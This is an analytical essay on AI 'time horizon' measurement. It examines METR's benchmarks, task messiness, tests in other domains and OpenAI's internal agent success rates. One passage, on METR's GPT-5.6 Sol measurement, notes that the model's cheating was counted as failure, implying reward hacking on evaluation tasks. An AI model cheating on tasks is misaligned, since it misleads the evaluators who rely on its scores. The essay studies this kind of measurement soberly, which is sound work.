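Disagreement between reviewers would also distort the success curve. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 10% of good solutions and wrongly accept 10% of bad ones. A system with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would still appear to succeed at half of one-hour tasks, because the errors would cancel out. But its apparent 80% horizon would be about 6 minutes instead of 12, since it would have to succeed 87.5% of the time to pass review 80% of the time.

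Reviewing also takes time. Maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes per solution, and contractors needed 8. At six runs on each of 228 tasks, one system produces 1,368 solutions, which would take maintainers 80 hours to review or contractors 182 hours. Those rates come from small code changes, and harder issues generally took longer to score. A program can mark the same runs with almost no human effort, so benchmark makers have a strong reason to choose tasks that a program can mark.

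### METR's November 2026 update

In November 2026 METR published results on longer tasks and on tasks that require more judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities continued to improve exponentially.

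METR estimated the human times for the longer tasks. Lee explained in April that timing people on such tasks would be expensive and that many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and three would cost $24,000.

Estimating human times avoids this cost but makes it harder to separate the effect of messiness from errors in the estimates. Someone who imagines a project going smoothly may leave out the days lost to unclear goals or a change of plan. If an estimate is four times too short, the task's true length is two doublings above its recorded length. At a slope of 0.6, this puts the log-odds of success 1.2 below the formula's prediction. Near 50% success, about four points of messiness would have the same effect. A gap between messy and clean tasks could therefore come partly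 from poor estimates, especially if people underestimate messy work more than clean work.

For one of the judgement tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier METR had rated their performance "clearly below the bar", while it rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can pass that bar and still not be one that METR's researchers would use. The ratings show that the models improved, but not how fast. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, and nobody can say whether the change in ratings is a larger or smaller improvement than that. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the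 update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify.

Newsroom America attributes the models' better results in coding partly to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Developers can easily use it for code and mathematics, because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. This difference would produce the benchmark bias that *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes.

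The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. People disagree about what the shortfall means, and METR's choice of tasks makes it harder to interpret. Kwa wrote in METR's January note that METR, like most benchmark makers, mostly creates tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in one or two years. A low score on a new task is therefore partly a result of how METR chose it. Fast improvement afterwards is also less surprising, because METR leaves out tasks it expects to remain impossible for longer.

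### A fixed handicap or a second dimension

Messiness might lower every system's performance by the same amount, which would leave the time scale intact. Or it might be a second dimension of difficulty, on which systems can improve at a different rate. Human completion time misses part of the difficulty in both cases, but the consequences for the time horizon are very different.

A fixed handicap requires one more term in METR's formula:

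log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t) − c · m

Here m is the number of points by which a task's messiness exceeds the suite's average, and c is how much each point lowers the log-odds of success. Setting the left side to zero gives the horizon for tasks of that messiness:

t = 2^((a − c·m)/b)

Each extra point of messiness divides the horizon by 2^(c/b). If b and c are the same for all systems, an eightfold increase in the horizon on clean tasks comes with an eightfold increase on messy ones. Systems can then still be compared by their horizons, and forecasters need only correct for the messiness of the work they care about.

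We can roughly estimate the size of that correction. Near a 50% success rate, 8 percentage points correspond to about 0.32 in log-odds, so with a slope of 0.6, one point of messiness has the same effect as multiplying human time by 1.45. A system with a one-hour horizon on tasks of average messiness would then have a horizon of about 10 minutes on tasks with the suite's highest score, 8. For a research paper, which scores 9 to 15, its horizon would be 7 minutes at the low end of that range and 43 seconds at the high end. These last two figures extrapolate beyond any task that Kwa and colleagues scored. But if horizons double every four months, even a reduction this large would delay progress on messy work by only one to two years.

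The delay stays the same only if messiness is unrelated to task length, or is related to it in the same way in real work as in METR's suite. Lee's argument suggests that long projects in real workplaces are messier than METR's long tasks. If messiness rose by half a point more with each doubling of human time in real work than it does in the suite, the slope for real work would be about 0.76 instead of 0.6, and a four-month doubling time would become about five months. Progress on real work would then be slower than METR's chart suggests, even if each point of messiness had the same effect on every system.

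If messiness is a second dimension, c differs between systems. For example, an older system might lose 0.3 in log-odds for each point of messiness and a newer one 0.5, both with a slope of 0.6. If their horizons were one hour and eight hours on tasks of average messiness, both would have a horizon of just under three minutes on tasks nine points messier. METR's chart would show three doublings, but the newer system would be no better on the messier tasks. Horizons would not be comparable between systems, because the same increase could mean a large improvement on messy work or none.

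The equal gains between 2023 and 2025 suggest that the handicap from messiness is fixed or even shrinking, because equal gains in success rate can be unequal gains in log-odds. For example, if success rates rose from 20% to 60% on the cleaner tasks and from 10% to 50% on the messier ones, the log-odds would rise by 1.8 on the cleaner tasks and 2.2 on the messier ones, so the gap in log-odds would narrow. But this evidence covers only tasks shorter than an hour with messiness scores of 8 or less, and it ends in May 2025. It can't show what happened on long tasks or on work that a program can't score.

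Other evidence better fits the idea that difficulty has a second dimension besides length. If developers mainly train models on tasks with checkable answers, that is a reason to expect slower progress on other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run trained models, though the two kinds of work may also differ in length. Kwa mentions an unexplained result from SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance software jobs, in which the price of a job had no correlation with a model's success rate. Price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes. If it is, something other than duration must determine which of these jobs a model can do.

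After removing the effect of task length, Kwa and colleagues still found an average correlation of 0.38 between different systems' results, which suggests that some tasks are hard across systems for reasons other than length. The correlation doesn't show whether systems are getting better at handling this extra difficulty as fast as they are at completing longer tasks, or more slowly.

An experiment could test whether messiness is a fixed handicap or a second dimension of difficulty. Researchers would build clean and messy tasks with the same human times, have several people complete each one, and use the same expert reviewers for both kinds. They would then test several generations of AI systems, including some trained mostly on automatically scored tasks. If messiness is a fixed handicap, the gap in log-odds of success between clean and messy tasks would be the same for every system and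 every task length. If it is a second dimension, systems with equal horizons on clean tasks would have different horizons on messy ones, and the gap between clean and messy tasks would be larger for systems trained mostly on automatically scored tasks.

The experiment would have to be large. With 100 unrelated tasks of each kind and success rates near 50%, the standard error would be about 0.28 in log-odds for one system's gap and up to 0.4 for the difference between two systems' gaps. Researchers could be confident of a change only if it exceeded about 0.8, which at a slope of 0.6 means that the ratio between clean and messy horizons changed by a factor of about 2.5. This would take 200 tasks, nearly as many as METR's whole January suite, and half of them would be messy tasks, which are the most expensive to time and score.

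## Tests outside software

Nearly all of METR's tasks, messy or clean, come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other kinds of work, longer tasks might still be harder for AI systems, but the time horizon might be far longer or shorter than in software. Or longer tasks might be no harder, in which case a time horizon would mean very little.

### METR's comparison of domains

In July 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied METR's method to benchmarks from other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* METR reports that horizons also grew exponentially in those fields but differed in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Many of the human times may be guesses, as Witkin objected.

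Human time can predict success well within each of two fields even when a system's horizons in them differ greatly. Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours in software and two minutes in using a computer by sight, with a slope of 0.6 in both. METR's formula could be exactly right in each field. But on a 15-minute task, the system would succeed 86% of the time in software and 15% of the time in computer use, so human time is a poor guide for someone who doesn't know which field the task comes from. A benchmark that mixes the two fields would also show a weaker link between human time and success than either field alone.

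Video understanding was a more serious problem. Nguyen and Fithian recount that Kwa and Cheng found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video tasks, and doubted the "soundness of the time horizon metric" for them. A likely reason is that people spend much of the time watching, as in Marcus's example of the two-hour film. Long texts raise the same problem. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on time horizons, points out that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

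Even when the correlation is low, some videos and questions may be consistently harder than others for AI systems, for reasons that human completion time doesn't capture. A low correlation also doesn't prevent ranking systems by how many questions they answer correctly.

### Workers' ratings of written tasks

The largest test outside software is a survey by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned each task into self-contained cases of about 150 words. The July 2026 revision covers 12,078 cases from 6,648 tasks, with answers from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

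People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers, without being told that AI had written them. Each person saw five answers to one case and scored them from 1 to 9 by how a manager would view them. A score of 7 or more means the answer is usable without edits, which Mertens and colleagues count as a success. The same person also estimated how long the case would take someone to complete, but nobody timed the work.

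The models succeeded 60% of the time, and how long a task takes humans made little difference. Each tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which takes a 60% success rate down to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues calculated a drop of 1.08 from METR's data, which would take 60% down to about 34%. In half of the 22 occupation groups, they could not distinguish the effect of human time from zero. But even the least precise of the 22 estimates, for farming, fishing and forestry, rules out an effect as large as the one in METR's data.

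With a slope this flat, time horizons become almost meaningless. The curve for all 41 models gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of less than three seconds. Near the 50% point, raising the success rate by one percentage point would lengthen the horizon by about 40%, compared with 5% if the slope were 0.6 per doubling. This is why Mertens and colleagues find that the best models' time horizon at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, although the failure rate takes more than two years to halve. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

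The strength of the link also depends heavily on how the data are averaged. When Mertens and colleagues sorted the cases into ten groups by duration, human time accounted for 91% of the variation in the groups' success rates. With a hundred groups, it accounted for 37%. For individual ratings, including human time improved the fit of their model by only about half a percent. Averaging removes the differences between tasks of similar length, which human time doesn't explain. The 83% figure for METR's software tasks also comes from averages, but over AI systems rather than tasks, so it can't be compared directly with any of these.

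### Why the slope is so flat

Inaccurate human times could make the slope look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by starting with METR's slope and adding random errors to the workers' times. The slope fell to 0.27 only when half of the times were wrong by a factor of more than 5.5, and they consider errors that large implausible.

That threshold is probably too high, because the simulation adds errors to the reported times as if they were exact. The reported times already contain the workers' mistakes, which make them more spread out than the true times. A rough calculation that allows for this gives a typical error of about 2.4-fold. The true times for the middle 80% of cases would then span a factor of about 7, instead of the factor of 50 that workers reported.

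An error of 2.4-fold is plausible, because METR's researchers are typically wrong by a factor of about 2 when they estimate human times for software tasks. If the workers were as accurate as METR's researchers, the true slope would be about 0.5 per tenfold increase, still only half of METR's. So timing errors could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Mertens and colleagues suggest that the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have definite solutions, while theirs are open-ended and draw on many kinds of knowledge. They also give a mathematical reason why the slope could differ. Suppose that a task succeeds only if the model gets through a chain of N steps that depend on one another, and that the chain grows with human time T as

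N = N₀ · T^γ

A larger γ makes the chain of dependent steps grow faster and the slope steeper. If γ were 1 on METR's tasks, a task ten times as long would have ten times as many dependent steps. All else equal, a slope a quarter as steep would then imply a γ of 0.25, and a task ten times as long would have 1.8 times as many. For example, a report may take a person longer because it has more sections, without each section depending on the one before.

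Subject matter alone does not explain the difference. In computer and mathematical occupations, which are closest to METR's tasks, the slope was 0.29, almost the same as in the whole survey. But the format of these cases was also very different from that of METR's tasks. The model received all the information it needed and gave one written answer of at most 700 words, so it never had to run a program, find its own mistake and try again. Workers reported that a computing case took about 20 hours on average, and a rater who spends a few minutes on an answer may miss faults that appear only when someone uses it.

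### Computer use

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents that operate a computer over many steps. Its 108 tasks require an agent to work through desktop programs and websites. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and a previous report, while new emails change what it has to do. Two annotators timed each task, and the median time was about 1.6 hours.

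XLANG Lab compared how hard the tasks are for people and for agents, sorting them into three levels for each. A task counts as easy for people if it takes them less than 30 minutes and hard if it takes more than two hours. It counts as easy for agents if five AI models earned more than 70% of the available points on average, and hard if they earned less than 30%.

| Human time | Easy for agents | Hard for agents |
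|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | not given | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | not given | 76.3% |

Tasks that took people longer were more often hard for agents, but even the quick ones were seldom easy. XLANG Lab attributes this to the perception and interaction the tasks require. The agents see the screen only in occasional screenshots. In a travel booking task, a pop-up window keeps moving, so the close button has moved by the time an agent clicks on it. A person closes the window without thinking about it. People can also check at a glance whether an edited image or video looks right, which agents can't do reliably.

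Tasks that took humans longer also tended to take the agents more work. The agents finished about a fifth of the quick tasks within 150 steps, but none of the long ones. XLANG Lab concludes that time-horizon trends measured on software tasks apply only partly to computer use.

These percentages rest on few tasks. They are consistent with groups of 9 quick, 61 medium and 38 long tasks, which would make the 11.1% a single quick task. If so, the true share of quick tasks that are easy for agents could be anywhere from almost none to nearly half. The 76.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because about 63% of all the tasks were hard for agents. With groups this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between quick and long tasks about 7% of the time.

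The link is clearer when only fully completed tasks count. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks lasting 137 to 163 minutes, or any longer ones. Longer tasks may simply have more checkpoints to fail, since a task has 27 on average and the agent must pass them all.

### Cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, computes horizons for tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), experts completed more than a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and AISI uses expert estimates of completion time for the rest. AISI reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

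AISI does not publish a correlation between human time and success. It calls horizons "inexact predictors of performance" because AI systems struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. It still prefers timed human attempts to the alternatives because it considers them a more objective measure of difficulty.

AISI can no longer use its tasks to tell whether length matters for the latest systems. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot compute a horizon. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six long tasks under the limit but solved it every time without the limit. If longer tasks use more tokens, the limit makes them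 harder, and part of the link between human time and failure comes from how AISI runs the test.

Other cybersecurity horizons show how much the result depends on whose completion times are used. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a personal research project, relied heavily on the times of the fastest teams in hacking competitions. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters recalls that the best AI systems he tested had a horizon of six minutes, when METR's figure for o3 was over an hour and a half. He agreed that the fast human times could explain much of the gap. If the winners' lead over typical experts is constant, using their times only shortens the horizon, but if it varies from task to task, human time will also predict AI success less well.

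Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later brought in ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found horizons of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. These models were newer, so the increase from six minutes doesn't show how much the better human times changed the result.

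### Human times from language models

Paying people to do long tasks is expensive, but asking a language model to estimate how long they would take costs almost nothing. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses such estimates for WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems. The benchmark's creator asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%, on each problem.

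The results look much like METR's. Horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every five months. But the four models that estimated how long the problems take people sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's creator made his own estimates for three problems before seeing theirs, and his were three to eight times shorter. He stresses that nobody knows the true times.

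The method may make the link between human time and AI success look stronger than it is. People take longer to reach a 95% score on a problem than a 25% score, and every AI run that reaches 95% has also passed 25%. Success must therefore fall as human time rises within each problem, so only comparisons between the 17 problems can test the link. The fitting method also allows only curves that fall with human time, so it could not have shown that longer tasks were easier.

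Another problem is that the models' estimates of human time may depend on how well AI systems did. To help the models judge difficulty, the benchmark's creator gave them programs that AI systems had written, along with the scores, and this information included whether any program had reached a certain score. If a model guesses a longer human time because AI systems scored poorly, its estimate reflects how hard the task is for AI. Such estimates would correlate with AI success even if actual human times did not. The same would be true of human times calculated from AI results, as in a method called BRIDGE.

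Even with these advantages, the link was inconsistent. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon for high scores than for low ones, though its horizon should be the same for both if human time measured difficulty properly. The creator of WeirdML suggests that a high score may depend on one brilliant insight that is quick to program, while a low score on another problem may take a lot of routine code. Both could take a person equally long, but the routine code would be much easier for AI systems. Part of the difference may come from bias in the fits, because GPT-5 passed nearly all the low thresholds and failed nearly all the high ones.

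Language models could still provide a fair test if they estimated human completion times without seeing any AI results. Researchers would first have to compare the estimates with real timings on similar tasks that the models had not seen in training. Random errors in the estimates would make the link between human time and AI success look weaker than it is. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a language model might overestimate human time on tasks that language models do poorly on, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

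### Whether a narrow range could explain the weak links

As Kwa argued about METR's own tasks, a correlation becomes weaker when the tasks are all of similar length. Most other studies cover a far narrower range than METR's factor of about 10,000. The size of the effect follows from the formula

R² = b²V / (b²V + E)

where V is the variance of the logarithm of human time, b is how steeply success changes with it, and E is the variance from everything else. METR's R² of 0.83 means that E is about a fifth of b²V. If a study used only tasks between half an hour and four hours, V would be about 5% as large, assuming that tasks are evenly spread in both cases. With the same b and E, R² would fall to about 0.2. A link as strong as METR's could therefore look weak just because of the choice of tasks.

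A narrow range of task lengths doesn't flatten the slope, however, as long as the relation is a straight line. The range of their tasks can't explain the flat slope that Mertens and colleagues found. When they left out METR's shortest tasks, METR's slope barely changed, from 1.08 to 0.99 per tenfold increase in length. For video understanding, a low correlation alone doesn't show whether the range was too narrow or length didn't matter.

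The range of task lengths probably matters for computer use. Tasks in the original OSWorld take people about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds at 83.5% of them in a corrected version of the benchmark. On *OSWorld 2.0*, where the median task is 48 times as long, it completes 20.6%. Between the two benchmarks, its log-odds of success fall by about 0.53 for each doubling of human time, close to the slope of 0.6 in the software examples. But *OSWorld 2.0* is also designed to be harder in ways other than length, so some of this fall has other causes.

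Choosing tasks by how hard they are for AI systems can make even the slope misleading. If a benchmark maker drops every task that current systems can do, the short tasks that remain will be unusually hard. XLANG Lab wanted complex workflows, so a task that takes people 20 minutes had to be demanding in some other way to be included. Mertens and colleagues may have had the opposite problem. They kept only cases that a language model could complete in text with the information provided, which probably removed many of the long tasks that AI systems would have failed.

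### Where the link is strong

| Domain | Source of human time | Link between human time and AI success |
|---|---|---|
| Software and research (METR) | Timed professionals, with estimates for about a third of tasks | Strong overall, weaker without the shortest tasks |
| Video understanding (Kwa and Cheng) | An existing benchmark | Weak enough for METR to doubt the measure |
| Written tasks from many occupations (Mertens and colleagues) | Estimates by the workers who rated the answers | Weak, with a quarter of METR's slope |
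| Computer use (XLANG Lab) | Two annotators per task | Moderate, but quick tasks are often hard |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | No published figure |
| Machine learning problems (*WeirdML Time Horizons*) | Estimates by four language models | Partly built into the method |

Software is the only field where researchers have used mostly timed human attempts to measure a strong link between human completion time and difficulty for AI. Cybersecurity may be a second, since its tasks are similar in form. In both fields, the AI system works mainly through text and commands, and a task usually takes a person longer because it has more steps that depend on earlier ones. The system has to carry out those steps itself, and an error in any of them can prevent it from producing a working program or a successful attack.

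In domains where human time is only weakly linked to difficulty for AI, tasks can be long or hard for other reasons. A question about a video takes a long time because the video is long, and a moving pop-up is hard for AI even if a person can close it quickly. The workers' survey suggests that the form of a task matters more than its subject, because human time predicted little even for computing tasks when the system only had to write a short answer.

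## Success rates on real work inside AI companies

AI companies can check whether longer tasks are harder for AI in real work, because their researchers now hand many of their own tasks to AI agents. OpenAI's agents did worse on longer research tasks in both March and October 2026, according to success rates it published that November. On tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

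### How OpenAI estimated length and judged success

The November figures build on a September report in which OpenAI described its method. The tasks were requests that members of its research organisation made to coding agents during their normal work. OpenAI grouped them by "the estimated time a human would take" instead of timing people. An AI system (an "agentic classifier") assessed whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain.

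This rule favours work that is easy to check. It is immediately clear whether a training run has started, but it may take months to learn whether an agent's advice on a research direction was good. The sample therefore has some of the bias of automatically scored benchmarks, although the tasks are real.

The success rates could also be too high. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people need a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier missed such mistakes, it counted failures as successes.

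Errors in the estimated lengths could make the link between length and success look weaker or stronger than it is. Each of OpenAI's bands covers only one doubling of human time, so errors of a factor of two, which are typical of METR's estimates, would put many tasks in the wrong band and make the link look weaker. But if the classifier estimated a task's length after seeing the agent struggle with it, the link could look too strong, as with the language models' estimates for WeirdML.

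Success rates also depend on whether people can help. OpenAI's September report found that, over the six months it covered, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the share was also over half in March, when agents completed 13% of these tasks alone, they completed more than 26% when people could help.

### Length and kind of work

The two bands are one doubling of task length apart, so the slope per doubling is the difference between their log-odds of success. In March, the log-odds were −1.21 on the shorter tasks and −1.90 on the longer ones, a fall of about 0.7. In October, they were −0.16 and −0.62, a fall of about 0.5.

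These slopes are close to the 0.6 in the earlier examples based on METR's tasks, and much steeper than the fall of about 0.08 per doubling in the workers' survey by Mertens and colleagues. OpenAI's agents write and run programs, while the survey's models only wrote an answer, so the difference supports the idea that length matters most when a task has many dependent steps.

Two bands are not much evidence, though, and the slope's precision depends on how many tasks they contain. In September, OpenAI omitted points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its chart. The standard error of the March slope would be about 0.5 with 50 independent sessions in each band, almost as large as the slope itself, and about 0.05 with 5,000.

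Success rates also differed widely between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's summary with figures from TechRadar and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
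| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running trained models for users) | 25% |

(Some of these categories are broad and may include others.)

Success rates for monitoring training runs and writing inference code differ by 2.4 in log-odds. At October's slope, length could produce just as large a gap if the tasks ranged from 15 minutes to eight hours, which is about five doublings of human time. Success falls by only 11 percentage points from the two-to-four-hour band to the next, but those are neighbouring lengths, while the two kinds of work are the most extreme ones. Comparing these gaps therefore doesn't show that the kind of task is a better guide to success than its length.

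The two effects may also be mixed together. If monitoring usually takes minutes and inference code usually takes a day, length could explain most of the gap in their success rates. The mix of tasks could also explain the gap between shorter and longer tasks. Suppose that monitoring makes up half of the shorter tasks but only 30% of the longer ones, that the rest is inference code, and that length has no effect on the success rate of either. The average success rate would still fall from 52% to 41%, the same 11 points that separated OpenAI's two bands in October.

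Someone who monitors a training run for four hours may spend most of that time waiting. If OpenAI counted the waiting as task time, monitoring would include many tasks that are long but easy. Success rates broken down by both task length and kind of work would show how much each contributes to success.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (21 November 2026), Naam argues that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do at work. He compares these horizons with 80% horizons on internal work at OpenAI and Google, taking Google's figures from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the company's newest model.

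METR's suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so Naam used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to estimate what METR would find. He also used the horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario.

| Source of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores of the matching models | 33 | 41 |
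| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Index score of the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best model on 1 September at 26.7 hours. Dividing this by 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. These multiples are about four times the 33 and 41 for the matching models, so much of their size comes from comparing the companies' work with a stronger model's predicted horizon. The 33 and 41 are therefore fairer tests of whether benchmark horizons carry over to real work.

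Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it finds that some components are being automated with humans still involved.

Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who inferred very short timelines from benchmark trends. Naam responds to three objections in an addendum: the index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

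The objection to the index has some merit. METR's 50% horizons have been four to eleven times as long as its 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of over 100 hours, which no measurement supports. But a large gap remains without the index. In June, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure, though it did not consider this measurement robust. The same ratios would give the model an 80% horizon of one to three hours, which is still 5 to 14 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

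A lead by Anthropic could affect the comparison with the best model in the industry, but not the figures of 33 and 41, which compare each company's work with what benchmarks predict for matching models. To have an 80% horizon on real work 33 times as long as OpenAI's, Anthropic would also need a lead of five doublings, or about 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, so nobody outside the company can check.

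Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. Benchmark makers try to ensure that every task has a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or to use data that nobody has. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, no system could complete more than 80% of all tasks, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable it was.

Drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two October figures gives a rough estimate of how much impossible tasks matter. The 80% horizon is 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's figures. If a fifth of the tasks in each band were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be 44 minutes, which would shrink the gap by a factor of nearly three but not close it. Assuming a slope of 0.6, a system with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours (33 times 12 minutes) should succeed at about 89% of two-to-four-hour tasks. If about half of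 those tasks were impossible, it would succeed at only 46%.

Another possible cause is that METR and OpenAI may be timing different people. METR uses the time of someone new to a project, and on its own code repository newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. OpenAI doesn't specify whether "a human" already knows its code. If it means one of its own researchers, a task it counts as two hours could count as ten hours or more by METR's convention. This difference alone could explain much of the 33-fold gap, and together with impossible tasks it might explain all of it. But METR's ratios come from four small issues, and the ratios are probably lower for long tasks, because a newcomer has to learn the code only once.

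### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. By contrast, Thomas Kwa had predicted in a comment on *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that benchmarks that better reflect economic value would be harder by a constant factor, but that AI performance on them would improve at a similar rate. The essay's poster expected slower improvement on them.

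OpenAI's figures for March and October fit either view, depending on the success rate chosen. With METR's curve drawn through the two bands in each month, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. That is not much slower than the doubling time of 131 days that METR found on its current suite for the period since 2023. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, because the curve became flatter.

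The 80% horizon may have grown more than estimated. The shortest tasks in the data take two hours, and both 80% horizons are far below that, so a small error in the slope changes them a lot. If the slope was about 0.58 in both months, the 50% and 80% horizons both grew fourfold. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be a much better guide to whether the 80% horizon is growing slowly.

### Why many ten-minute jobs remain unautomated

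In May 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI raised a related puzzle in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* The best AI systems then had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing them themselves. Some people may have been underusing AI, but Ho thought three more basic reasons explained why many jobs of an hour or even ten minutes remained unautomated.

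A horizon applies to a particular kind of task. Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's point that if researchers had measured horizons on chess, computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. Those computers could not have done a day's office work.

Ho argues that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or more, and a system's time horizon is far shorter at that level than at 50%.

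The need for high reliability varies, however. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. They valued the agents this highly even though the agents fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. A failure does much less harm when a researcher can spot the bad result and discard it than when an agent has sent the wrong email to a customer.

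Ho's remaining reason is that real work depends on context, which METR's self-contained tasks mostly don't require. He went through his emails, such as requests for feedback and follow-ups to conversations about a project. An AI system could write a plausible reply to any of them in seconds, but it wouldn't know what he and the senders had discussed in person or what he wanted to happen next. Giving it access to his calendar would be easy, but recording his conversations would require new equipment, raise privacy problems and change how people behave around each other.

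The need for context also explains how a short job can be hard for AI without contradicting METR's results. A manager can answer an email in five minutes because she has worked on the project for two years. An AI system needs some of what she learned in that time to write an equally good reply. Someone new to the company would take far longer than she does, and METR's convention would count the newcomer's time. By that measure, many jobs that take an experienced employee ten minutes are tasks of several hours.

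A long task is harder than its parts done separately, because each part depends on knowing what happened in the others, and when the result is bad, someone has to work out which part caused it. This is one reason to expect human time to matter. For the same reasons, Ho calls it absurd to think that a system that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy, even though any job can in principle be split into tiny pieces.

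### Tasks that researchers chose to delegate

Researchers chose which tasks to give OpenAI's agents, and their choices changed during the year. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI warns that part of the rise in success may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

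Its September report gives a reason to take this warning seriously. Between January and August, agents' output grew in every category of research work, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, where agents later had their highest success rates. If these two kinds of work became a larger share of the tasks, average success would have risen even without better models. But researchers also started to delegate higher-level work. They may have given agents harder tasks of the same estimated length, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

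Selection can also distort the measured effect of task length within a single month. A researcher might give an agent almost any half-hour job, because a failure wastes little time, but give it a day's work only when the task looks suitable. The long tasks in the sample would then be unusually easy for their length, and the slope for all research work would be steeper than 0.5.

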